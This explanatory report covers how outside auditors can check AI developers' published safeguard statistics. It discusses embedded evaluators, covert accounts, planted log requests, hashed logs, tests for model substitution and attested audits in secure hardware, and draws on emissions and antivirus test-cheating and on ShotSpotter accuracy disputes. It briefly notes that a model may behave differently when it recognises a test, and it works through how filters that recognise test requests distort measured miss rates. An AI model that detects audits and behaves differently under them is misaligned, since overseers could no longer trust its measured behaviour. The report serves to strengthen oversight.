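OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access", but critics think the programme falls well short of that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage employees from sharing embarrassing information.

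Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI had fired him and two other safety employees that autumn, so he has a grievance, but he has inside knowledge of how such an investigation works. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, so the critics are right on the plain meaning of Altman's words.

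Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme doesn't meet the pledge but is glad that OpenAI set it up voluntarily and with credible partners.

Starting narrowly has practical advantages too. Outsiders with unrestricted access to a company will see secrets unrelated to their work, and a leak could end the experiment. A small team with a clear question is more likely to finish. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment after the pilot, in early 2027, but haven't settled the details.

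An auditor can check a safeguard statistic with less access than an employee has. With complete logs for one filter and permission to read a random sample of them, an auditor could verify the filter's trigger rate without reading the company's internal messages. Broad access matters more for finding out which statistics to check, because it lets auditors learn what employees know, such as which dashboards they distrust and which tests the team dropped without announcing it.

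Whether an audit finds errors depends partly on who chooses what to check. Suppose a developer publishes 20 safeguard figures and five are badly wrong. An auditor who picks five at random and checks them properly has about an 81% chance of catching at least one of the bad ones. If the developer picks the five, the chance could be zero. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give evaluators any further information they request, or a specific reason for refusing.

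### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar promise before Altman, saying that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, this was a commitment to an ongoing arrangement, which is more than OpenAI's fixed-term pilots offer. The arrangement's value will depend on the same details of scope, staff access and publication. NPR's November article mentions the programme only as something Anthropic had said it would set up.

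After the monitoring exercise in March 2026, METR used internal Anthropic data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. METR was therefore able to check a developer's published statement and publish an unwelcome result. However, the assessment covered the pace of research, so it provides no evidence about Anthropic's trigger or false-positive rates.

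### Protecting users' conversations

Auditors can do much of this work without reading private conversations. For a recount, they can write a query, have the developer's staff run it under observation, and take away only the totals. The system should withhold results for very small groups, since a result such as "one user at this hospital triggered the weapons filter" identifies someone. It should also limit overlapping queries, because subtracting one total from another can reveal a single person's record. Adding a little random noise to the totals also helps protect privacy. An error of ten hardly affects a count of 11,600 blocks but would ruin an estimate for a field with only 15.

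Regrading is harder, because somebody has to read the text. It is usually safest for a few vetted specialists to work on the developer's premises, using its machines, and leave with grades but no quotations. Charnock and colleagues point out that on-site work allows stronger physical security than remote access, and suggest limits on what evaluators can take away.

Sending redacted samples to outside graders is cheaper but less accurate. For example, a virology question may look alarming if a privacy filter has removed the detail that the user works in a hospital laboratory. The auditor can measure this effect on site by having one group of specialists grade the full text of 200 exchanges and another group grade the redacted versions. If the grades often differ, the redacted sample can't support a precise false-positive rate. The auditor should also choose the sample before anyone redacts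 it, so that the developer can't drop an awkward conversation by claiming it was too private to share.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI systems could summarise material that is too sensitive to share. Using these summaries to audit safeguards is risky unless people check a sample of them, because a model that fails to recognise a disguised weapons request will probably leave the important part out of its summary.

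### Who pays, who selects and who may publish

Most outside assessors depend on the developer in some way. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers payment to all its third-party assessors, some of whom decline, and never makes payment depend on the results. Even so, an assessor that hopes for another contract has a reason to please the developer. Transluce is taking no money for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Charging every developer a fee and letting an independent body assign the auditors would reduce this dependence further.

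Besides having a financial tie to OpenAI, Goodfire will help it improve its models as well as assess them, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings may be excellent, but they deserve less weight than those of an auditor with no stake in the product. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. Apollo Research bars staff from evaluating any organisation in which they have a financial interest.

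OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It needs some power of this kind because the team will see unreleased models, but it could also use that power to keep out the most critical candidates. If the assessor published how many people the developer rejected, with a general reason for each, readers could at least see whether this was happening.

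Auditors' publication rights have improved. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts required assessors to get written approval for any publication, and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers shared internal models and information, then approved which non-public information METR could disclose before METR wrote the public version. Transluce's editorial control is clearly better than needing approval for the whole report, but the ban on internal-only models leaves a large gap.

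Developers also want time to fix problems before results are published, and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles include this. Such a delay makes sense for a working jailbreak, but much less for a miscounted false-positive rate, which attackers can't exploit and customers may be relying on in the meantime. If the developer fixes something before publication, the report should still give the original result and its date.

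### Reading a redacted report

A redacted report can still justify a firm conclusion. If an independent auditor writes that it recounted the blocks and found the published rate correct to within a tenth, readers can reasonably believe it even if the developer has removed the query and the raw counts. They have to trust the auditor's competence and honesty, but that is better than trusting the company that benefits from the number. In METR's November report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The report still includes METR's conclusion, but outsiders can't check the reasoning behind it.

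Omissions from the report are harder to interpret. If it doesn't mention missed harm, the auditor may have found none, may not have looked, or may have found some in a model it couldn't write about. A reader should look for a list of the requests the developer refused and a statement of whether the redactions affect the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues would require that statement. Without either, the reader should assume only that the auditor checked what the report describes.

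The auditor can make omissions easier to detect by publishing the list of claims before starting work and giving each one a verdict at the end, such as confirmed, corrected or impossible to check. If the list has 12 claims and the report confirms nine, corrects one and redacts two, readers know that at most three claims were wrong and which two to ask about.

Safeguard statistics should need fewer redactions than most findings. Attackers could use a filter's exact rules or a transcript of a working jailbreak, but they would gain very little from knowing that 12% of last month's blocks were mistakes. A developer that redacts such a rate should have to explain what harm publishing it would do.

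## Making sure the tested system and the records are the real ones

An auditor can recount every block correctly and still reach a false conclusion if customers use a different system from the one tested or if the log is missing entries. This can happen in four main ways.

- The tested configuration differs from the one users get.
- The configuration changes after the test.
- Known testers get different treatment from ordinary users.
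- The records are incomplete.

All four can happen without any intent to deceive. A developer may test through the API while most people use an app, replace a filter during routine maintenance, or lose log entries when a server crashes. Special treatment of testers usually requires a decision, but the decision may be innocent. For example, a developer might exempt testers' accounts from suspension so they can finish their work, but then the test can't measure how well suspensions protect the product. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, even though nobody planned this. Outsiders usually can't tell from the result whether the cause was an accident or deliberate deception, and makers of other products have deceived testers deliberately.

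### Volkswagen's diesel cars

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports exhaust measurements from three diesel cars driven on ordinary roads, mostly in California. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, paid for the work. The US limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases, was about 0.043 grams per kilometre. A California state laboratory also ran two of the cars through the official test.

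| Car | On the road | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit |
| C | Within the limit, except about 10 times over it on hills | Not tested |

The researchers had checked all three cars for fault codes and found none. They also started the road tests with warm engines, whereas the official test includes a cold start, when emissions are normally higher. That difference should have made emissions lower on the road than in the laboratory.

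The researchers didn't accuse anyone of cheating, and they limited their conclusions to the three cars. They were right to be careful, because a car can fail badly on hills without any trick, as Car C shows. The university later confirmed that Volkswagen had made the two worst cars (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015).

The proof that Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests came from its cars' software. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software detected when a car was being tested and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the US. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the agency's explanation that the software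 used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure. These inputs closely matched the official test procedure, so the software could easily recognise it.

The EPA issued its notice of violation on September 18, 2015, sixteen months after the researchers' report. Daly and Krisher (2015) reported that the software had fooled the agency for seven years. A week after the notice, the EPA (2015) told manufacturers it might test any car under conditions drivers could reasonably expect in normal use, in addition to the standard tests. California's air regulator, CARB, also told them it would use enhanced tests on diesel cars.

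The European Union was already moving to road tests. Its research centre, the JRC, had studied the method since 2007, and AECC's *Real Driving Emissions* dates the adoption of the test procedure to May 2015, four months before the scandal. According to ICCT (2016), the EU then allowed new diesel models to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road from September 2017, and up to 1.5 times by January 2020. An AI auditor could similarly decide in advance how far a safeguard's results in ordinary use may differ from its results in the developer's own test.

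DVSA's *Vehicle Market Surveillance Unit programme results 2017* reports that UK government tests found no evidence of similar test-detecting software in other manufacturers' vehicles, but every manufacturer's vehicles emitted more nitrogen oxides on the road and the test track than in the laboratory. An unrepresentative test can therefore mislead people about a whole industry even when most companies don't cheat.

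### Special versions for antivirus laboratories

On April 30, 2015, three antivirus testing laboratories, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin, announced that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had sent them products that used a detection engine from another company, Bitdefender. The versions most users had turned that engine off by default and used Qihoo's own engine instead, which the laboratories said gave weaker protection and probably more false alarms. They withdrew Qihoo's certifications for the year. A few days later they did the same to Tencent, after finding changes in its products that improved test results but did little for users.

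A laboratory can avoid this trick by downloading the product from the same place as customers and leaving the settings alone. That wouldn't have caught Volkswagen, because regulators and customers had identical cars.

AI has had at least one case like the antivirus one. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place on Chatbot Arena's public ranking. Meta hadn't released that version, and the one it did release later ranked 32nd. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its launch post, but many readers of the ranking assumed they could download the model in second place.

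### Account types and silent updates

In a letter to GAO quoted by Brinsa, SpaceXAI says it "provides unique moderation policies for registered, paid US account holders". The quoted sentence doesn't explain how those policies differ, but a test on free accounts can't establish what Grok refuses for paid US accounts, or vice versa.

GAO's investigators upgraded to paid accounts during some of their tests. If a platform applies different rules to paying users, the configuration they were testing changed partway through. Testers should therefore record the account type with every answer.

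A filter can also change while the product keeps its name. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology filter in August, the new one reached the Claude apps before some cloud services, so customers had different safeguards depending on where they used Fable 5. Anthropic announced that change, but a developer could adjust a filter's threshold without telling anyone.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose automated monitoring of how the API behaves, with a new review after each major release or serious incident. GAO didn't release the results of its spring tests until November 18, after all four companies had reported improvements to their safeguards.

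### Covert accounts and random dates

Developers openly treat some testers differently, for instance by giving government bodies versions without filters. Secret differences are much harder to detect because a declared tester sees only their own results. GAO's tests avoided this problem because the companies didn't know about them, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). But GAO had no declared accounts to compare with its covert ones, so its results can't show whether known testers would have been treated more strictly.

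A matched test can show this.

1. The developer agrees that covert testing will take place at some point in the next year, and an independent body keeps the list of accounts.
2. The auditor opens accounts in pairs, with the same country, subscription, age and history of ordinary use.
3. A coin toss decides which account in each pair the auditor declares to the developer.
4. Both accounts send equivalent requests during the same hours, from separate networks. Identical texts would give the pair away, so the auditor writes two versions of each request and tosses a coin to assign them.
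5. Graders who don't know which account is which count the blocks and harmful answers.

If declaring an account makes no difference, the chance that the declared account gets stricter treatment in all eight pairs is at most 1 in 256. The auditor can use harmless requests on sensitive topics, which are less likely to get the accounts banned than real attacks. But these requests only reveal differences in how readily the filters block, so a full check of jailbreak resistance still needs real attacks.

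Testing on random dates helps catch safeguards that change from day to day. Suppose a developer turns off a slow second-stage filter on the busiest tenth of days to save computing power. A tester who picks 12 days at random has about a 72% chance of including at least one day when the filter is off, and picking 29 days raises the chance to 95%. Each day's test must also be large enough to detect the missing filter. A fixed schedule could miss all of those days even if nobody is cheating, for example if the tester always works on quiet Sundays.

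### Is it still the same model?

Providers can save money by serving a cheaper model than the one they advertise. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider might, intentionally or not, substitute a smaller model, one from a different family or a retrained variant. This matters for a safeguard audit because the substitute may refuse different requests than the advertised model.

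Researchers have developed statistical tests that need only the text of the answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares the provider's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. For each request, the tester scores the provider's answer and many answers from the trusted copy, then notes where the provider's answer ranks among them. Every rank should be about equally common if the models are the same, so if the provider's answers cluster near the top or bottom, the models probably differ. A provider can make detection harder by sending only some requests to a different model.

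*API-TAIL* (2026) tests for such partial substitution by measuring how unlikely each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. Legitimate settings, such as a higher temperature (more randomness in choosing words), shift this measure for the whole batch of answers together. A substitute model produces individual answers that remain unlikely at any temperature.

The researchers collected 143,955 answers, including some from 26 honest services running two openly available models. The test wrongly flagged each honest service at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute model produced a tenth of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

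The test is good enough for screening but not for an accusation. An honest provider tested every day for a month, with a 6.9% chance of a false alarm each time, would have about an 88% chance of at least one. The auditor should collect a fresh batch of answers after an alarm, because two false alarms in a row on independent batches would happen less than 0.5% of the time.

Both tests require a copy of the advertised model, so an outsider working alone can't use them on Claude or GPT. An on-site auditor could check without such a copy by recording several hundred answers from the audited system, then sending the same requests to the public product and comparing the results.

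Comparing writing styles won't reveal a change to a separate filter, so the auditor should also record which requests get blocked. The best test requests are harmless ones near the filter's blocking threshold, since a small change in it won't affect requests that are always or never blocked. Suppose the audited system blocks 100 of 200 such requests, while the public product blocks 70. If both used the same filter, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

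### How far a developer can manipulate an outside test

Auditors can't fully make up for a lack of inside access by choosing their questions cleverly. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot and colleagues (2024) studied auditors who estimate an average property of a decision system, such as whether it approves two groups of people equally often. They assumed that the platform running the system may change it after the audit, as long as it still gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. They proved that if the system is flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy for choosing questions beats random sampling.

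A few well-chosen answers can reveal the rule a very simple system follows, but a highly flexible system can give exactly those answers and behave in any way at all on other cases. The proof covers systems that sort cases into categories, as a safeguard filter does. An auditor who wants a false-positive rate should therefore prefer a random sample of realistic requests to a small set of clever ones.

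Random sampling helps only if the developer can't recognise the test requests. Suppose a filter misses 20% of ordinary users' harmful requests but only 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises four fifths of the test requests, the measured miss rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20%, or 5.6%. An auditor who knows roughly what share went unrecognised can still set a limit:

$$\text{true miss rate} \le \frac{\text{measured miss rate}}{\text{share of test requests not recognised}}$$

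Here the limit is 28%. If the developer recognises every request, there is no limit, and the auditor learns nothing about ordinary users even from a perfect score. Auditors therefore have a strong reason to spend money on good covert accounts before buying a larger test.

### Planting requests that must appear in the log

Auditors can also use covert accounts to check the records. An auditor who samples from a log can find errors in its entries but can't find entries that the developer left out. To detect those, the auditor needs to know independently about some events that should be in the log, such as the covert accounts' own activity.

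The auditor sends requests from covert accounts over several weeks and records the time, text, model name and result of each. Many of the requests should trigger the filter, because a developer that wants a lower trigger rate would delete blocked requests from the log. The auditor then asks for the complete log and looks for every planted request. If the auditor named the covert accounts, the developer could restore their deleted entries before handing over the log.

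Suppose a filter blocked 11,600 exchanges and the developer dropped 1,600 of the blocks from the log at random. By the same arithmetic as for faulty records, an auditor who had planted 21 of the blocked exchanges would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing from the log. If the developer dropped only 1% of blocks, the auditor would need to plant about 300.

An entry may be missing for reasons other than fraud, such as a server failure that day or a log that excludes a particular cloud service. The auditor should check whether the missing requests share a product, date or account type, because a shared trait often points to the cause. Planted requests can also reveal wrong entries, such as a fallback that the log records as an ordinary answer.

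Developers that store no conversations for some customers can still take part by keeping only the time, the filter decision and a code for each request. This is enough to match a planted request without its text.

### Fixing the log before choosing the sample

A developer that knows which log entries an auditor will examine could correct only those. To prevent this, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash of each day's log before the auditor chooses entries. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code.

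The developer can combine the entries' fingerprints in pairs and keep combining the results until one fingerprint is left. The auditor can then check one entry without seeing the others. Here is an example with four entries.

| Entry | Record | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, allowed | 12 |
| 2 | 09:01, blocked | 45 |
| 3 | 09:02, blocked | 80 |
| 4 | 09:03, allowed | 33 |

The developer combines two fingerprints by multiplying the left one by 7 and the right one by 3, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. Entries 1 and 2 give 84 + 135 = 219, so their combined fingerprint is 19. Entries 3 and 4 give 560 + 99 = 659, so theirs is 59. Combining 19 and 59 gives 133 + 177 = 310, so the developer publishes 10 as the fingerprint of the day's log.

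The auditor then picks entry 3 at random. The developer hands over that entry, the fingerprint of entry 4 (33), and the combined fingerprint of entries 1 and 2 (19). The auditor computes entry 3's fingerprint, 80, combines it with 33 to get 59, and then combines 19 with 59 to get 10, which matches the published fingerprint. If the developer had changed entry 3 to "allowed" overnight and its fingerprint had become 81, the combined fingerprint of entries 3 and 4 would be 66 and that of the whole log would be 31. The auditor would notice the change because 31 doesn't match the published 10.

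Two-digit fingerprints are easy to forge, but real ones have 256 bits. Even for a log with 20 million entries, the developer has to supply only about 25 extra fingerprints, under a kilobyte of data, for each entry the auditor checks. The developer should also add a secret random number to each entry before computing its fingerprint. Otherwise, someone could guess a short request, compute its fingerprint and find out whether a user had sent it.

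The auditor should use a public source of randomness to choose entries, such as a lottery drawn after the fingerprint is published, so that neither side can influence the choice. The developer should also publish the number of entries and blocks each day, so that anyone can check those totals against the trigger rate it later reports.

A published fingerprint proves only that the log hasn't changed since publication. A developer could delete blocks first and then publish an accurate fingerprint of the shortened log. An auditor can check for such deletions by planting requests and demanding proof that each one is in the fingerprinted log.

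### Audits inside secure hardware

Secure hardware can tie a test result to a particular model and then show users that they are getting that model. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs inside. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software it loaded.

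Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built an audit that runs inside a secure environment. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test. The environment then starts from published software and proves its identity to the developer and the auditor. The developer uploads the encrypted model and the auditor uploads the encrypted test, so neither sees what the other uploaded. After the test, the environment releases one overall result and signs a statement linking that result to fingerprints of the model, the test program and the test data. The statement goes into a public log.

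When a customer later uses the model in another secure environment, the hardware checks that the model's fingerprint matches the audited one, and the customer gets a signed statement with each answer. This would rule out both a special version for testers and an unannounced replacement of the model, at least for customers who check the signatures.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud and wrote 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor. The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but the prices in its table, $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the prototype and $0.12 for a graphics processor, differ by a factor of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches ordinary processors without the secure environment. Schnabl and colleagues expect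 that secure graphics processors could reduce the overhead to about five times, though in 2025 several of these couldn't yet be combined to run a larger model.

Compression creates another problem because the hardware can prove that a compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. On a general exam benchmark, the compressed model got 51.4% of questions right in the secure environment, while the uncompressed one got 58.9% on a graphics processor. On a test of toxic prompts, the compressed model gave toxic answers 2.4% of the time and the uncompressed one 2.6%, a difference of one answer in 500. A developer that wants to publish a safeguard figure for the full model should therefore test the full model.

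The attestation also can't show that the test was good. It would be just as valid for a test with 50 easy prompts and a careless grader. Readers can't inspect a secret test set, so they have to rely on the auditor and regulator who approved it. The auditor could reduce this problem by publishing each test set after retiring it, so that anyone could check it against the fingerprint in the log.

Everyone also has to trust the hardware maker, which was Amazon in the prototype. Researchers have broken some secure environments. Running the audit on several makers' hardware makes a false result harder to produce, but it also makes the model easier to steal, because a single broken environment could leak it.

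The prototype's biggest gap for safeguard statistics is that it covers only the model. A developer would also need to put its filters, thresholds and account rules inside the secure environment. Monitoring accounts over time would be especially awkward, because the design erases everything after each session to protect users' privacy.

A secure environment could run a filter on live traffic and sign the daily totals of requests and blocks so that the developer couldn't alter them afterwards. It would count only the traffic that passed through it, so an auditor would have to plant requests to find out whether the developer was routing some customers' requests around it.

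## What other industries learned from checking self-reported safety figures

City auditors, regulators and bank supervisors checked companies' own safety figures long before AI developers published theirs. Volkswagen and the antivirus companies cheated on outside tests, but in the four cases below even honest companies could have produced misleading figures, because the figures depended on who defined an error and who looked for one.

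### ShotSpotter's 97% accuracy

ShotSpotter is a network of street microphones used to detect gunfire. Software flags bangs that might be gunshots, and company employees listen to the recordings and decide, usually within a minute, whether to alert the police. The company, now called SoundThinking, has long claimed that the system is 97% accurate with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It calculates that rate as the share of alerts sent when there was no gunfire, so the rate doesn't measure how many harmless bangs the system correctly ignores.

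The company paid a consultancy to check these claims. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) covers about 672,000 alerts from 2019 to 2021. It confirms an accuracy of 97.69% and puts false positives at 0.36% of alerts, or about 2,400. The other errors were mostly shootings that the system missed, dismissed or put in the wrong place.

Edgeworth took the number of alerts from ShotSpotter's own system and the number of errors from customers' complaints. When a police department reported a possible error, ShotSpotter reviewed the incident and decided whether it had made one. A false alert counted as an error only if an officer realised it was false, someone reported it and ShotSpotter agreed. An officer who finds an empty street usually can't tell whether anyone fired a gun there, so most false alerts probably go unrecognised.

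Some customers rarely complained, so Edgeworth tested whether this affected the accuracy figure. When it removed up to a tenth of customers, starting with those who had reported the fewest potential errors, the figure fell by less than one percentage point. The result was much the same when it instead assumed that these customers had complained as often as the customer at the fifth or tenth percentile.

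These tests can show that a few customers that reported unusually little didn't distort the average, but they can't detect under-reporting by everyone. If every police department reported only one in 20 of its false alerts, the true share would be 7.2% instead of 0.36%, and removing the departments that reported least would barely change the result. Edgeworth could have learned more from the departments that complained most, since their figures should be closest to the truth. In its tests, removing the customers that reported least lowered the accuracy figure every year, as you would expect if under-reporting inflated it.

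Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) repeated the exercise with the same kind of data and found an accuracy rate of 97.63% for 2022. It lists 270,367 alerts for that year but 276,132 after excluding some accounts, although exclusions can't increase the total. The error hardly affects the result, but anyone rechecking the figures would have caught it.

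Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) object that customers' error reports can't replace rigorous testing and that the company hadn't published false-positive and false-negative rates measured under realistic conditions. The company's website has a page titled *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system for false alerts?* The page answers with the 0.5% figure, which it attributes to Edgeworth.

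### What Chicago's records could show

*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) used the city's records of what happened after each alert, data that ShotSpotter didn't control. Between January 2020 and May 2021, police responded to 50,176 alerts. In 4,556 of those cases, they recorded a crime that probably involved a gun.

The report's summary gives this as 9.1% of police responses. But 8,346 of the records had no outcome, and among the 41,830 that did, the share is 10.9%. If every missing outcome had been a gun crime, the share of all alerts would be 25.7%. The true share is probably near the bottom of this range, but the records alone aren't enough to prove it.

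None of these percentages measures how often ShotSpotter was right. The most common outcome code, used for 29,480 alerts, was "Other Police Service", which doesn't show whether anyone fired a gun. Some of the 4,556 cases may not have confirmed the alert, because the category included illegal gun possession. If police answered an alert set off by fireworks and found someone carrying an illegal gun, the case would count.

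The unit of analysis also mattered. The city's data contained 8,379 ShotSpotter records tagged as duplicates. The Inspector General kept those still classed as ShotSpotter alerts because it wanted to know what each police response had produced. That made sense for measuring police work, but someone measuring the detector would want to count each shooting once.

SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* replied that the Inspector General had audited how police used the tool, not how well it worked. This is correct, but the report still supports the narrower conclusion that responding to an alert rarely produced documented evidence of a gun crime, which matters a lot to a city paying $33 million for three years of service.

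### New York's formula

New York's police had a contract that required 90% performance, and the company usually achieved it. New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024, explains the formula:

$$\text{performance}=\frac{\text{alerts}}{\text{alerts}+\text{missed shootings}+\text{shootings wrongly dismissed}}$$

The formula treats every alert as correct, so a false alert raises the score. In February 2022, the system sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five others, which gave it a score of 78%. Another 165 alerts would have raised the score to 90%, even if fireworks had set off all of them.

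The formula also counts unconfirmed alerts as detections, but counts a missed shooting only if police confirmed it. The highest confirmation rate in any month the auditors sampled was 20%. At that rate, 21 of Manhattan's 105 alerts would be confirmed shootings, and with 30 confirmed shootings missed, the detection rate would be 41%. This is only an illustration, because the 20% is a citywide figure from a different month, but it shows how much of the 78% could come from unconfirmed alerts.

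The auditors then looked at what police found when they arrived. These are the results for June 2023.

| Police finding | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, for example firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
| Total | 940 | 100% |

Officers spent about 427 hours that month on alerts that they didn't confirm.

### Unconfirmed alerts are not false alerts

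SoundThinking (2024) called the audit "gravely flawed", mainly because a real shooting often leaves nothing for the police to find. Revolvers don't eject shell casings, someone firing from a car may drive off with the casings inside, and people who know casings can be traced may pick them up. Witnesses may refuse to talk and cameras may point the wrong way. The police department made similar points and added that it doesn't track whether detectives later confirm a shooting.

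These are good objections to counting the 771 unconfirmed alerts as errors, but they apply equally to the company's figures, which include them as successes. The June data alone show only that between 13% and 95% of alerts were real.

Both sides have made claims that the data don't support. New York City Comptroller Brad Lander said in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) that "false positives" sent officers out to car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87% of the time. That figure counts unconfirmed alerts as well as unfounded ones. The data don't support the company's 0.5% either, because police classed 5% of the June alerts as unfounded. June is only one month, and firecrackers are probably more common just before Independence Day. However, Boston's records also suggest that 0.5% is too low. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts (2024), a civil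 liberties group, police there found no evidence of gunfire in nearly 70% of alerts and identified over 10% as fireworks.

The company's own claims can narrow the range. SoundThinking says that 75% to 80% of shootings in New York are not reported to the 911 emergency line. In June 2023, 89 of the 122 confirmed shootings had a matching 911 call. If those 89 shootings were 20% to 25% of the real shootings that ShotSpotter detected, it detected between 356 and 445, and 38% to 47% of its alerts were correct.

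This estimate depends heavily on the share of shootings that go unreported. Edgeworth cites a Brookings Institution figure of 88%, which would imply that about 79% of the alerts were real. But the Brookings researchers used ShotSpotter data to estimate the amount of gunfire. Any false alerts in that data would look like shootings that nobody reported, so using the 88% as evidence that the alerts were real is partly circular.

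Holidays provide another check. Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents criminal defendants and opposes the system, obtained police records of 75,266 alerts from 2015 to 2024. Police had confirmed 16.57% of them. Around July 4, alerts rose by 200% to 250% while the confirmation rate fell. If real gunfire had stayed at its normal level, at least two thirds of those holiday alerts would have been false. The true share may be lower because some people celebrate by firing guns into the air, but fireworks very likely explain at least some of the increase.

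Better evidence would be fairly cheap to collect, because the company already keeps the audio. Independent specialists could listen to a random sample of alerts mixed with recordings of known gunfire and fireworks, without being told which was which. An AI developer that counts a block as wrong only when a user complains will get a very low error rate for the same reason ShotSpotter does.

### What the cities did

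Chicago's mayor scrapped ShotSpotter in 2024. According to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026), the city then planned trials in six police districts, partly to "independently evaluate vendors' claims" under real conditions before making a long-term investment. SoundThinking was among nine bidders for the new contract. *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (Lum, 2026) reports that on November 18, 2026, the council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay.

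New York's police, by contrast, agreed to renew their contract with SoundThinking for three years, although the Comptroller had recommended that they not renew without a more thorough evaluation. In February 2025 the Comptroller declined to register the renewal, on procedural grounds unrelated to the audit. When SoundThinking announced the renewal, it cited an average monthly accuracy of 94% in 2024 alongside the contract's 90% target, so the dispute about accuracy had evidently not changed how the company reported it.

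The police in Fall River, Massachusetts, dropped the system in 2018 based on their own experience with it, and their chief put its accuracy at 50%, according to The New Bedford Light.

### Europe's moderation error rates

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish the kind of figure that ShotSpotter chose to publish. Platforms that moderate content automatically must report indicators of the accuracy and "possible rate of error" of their systems. The largest ones, with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report twice a year and break these indicators down by official EU language. The breakdown is useful because a filter that works well in English may work poorly in Maltese, and an overall average would hide the difference.

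The Act doesn't define the error rate. Suppose a platform automatically removes a million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal 5,000 of the wrong removals, and the platform restores 4,000 of those posts. Users also appeal 15,000 correct removals and lose. The platform could honestly report an error rate of 5% (wrong removals as a share of all removals), 0.4% (restored posts as a share of all removals) or 20% (restored posts as a share of appeals).

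| Method | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Successful appeals as a share of removals | 4,000 / 1,000,000 | 0.4% |
| Experts grade a random sample of removals | 50,000 / 1,000,000 | About 5% |
| Successful appeals as a share of appeals | 4,000 / 20,000 | 20% |

The first method also gives the platform an incentive to discourage appeals. If the platform hid its appeal button and half as many people appealed, the error rate would fall to 0.2% even though its decisions were no better. None of the three methods counts harmful posts that the system missed, though a reader could reasonably expect an "error rate" to include them.

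The largest platforms began publishing these reports in 2023. The European Commission adopted standard templates in November 2024, and platforms had to start collecting data for them in July 2025. A change in a platform's figures since the early reports might therefore come from a change in how it counted, so those reports aren't a reliable baseline for judging whether moderation has improved.

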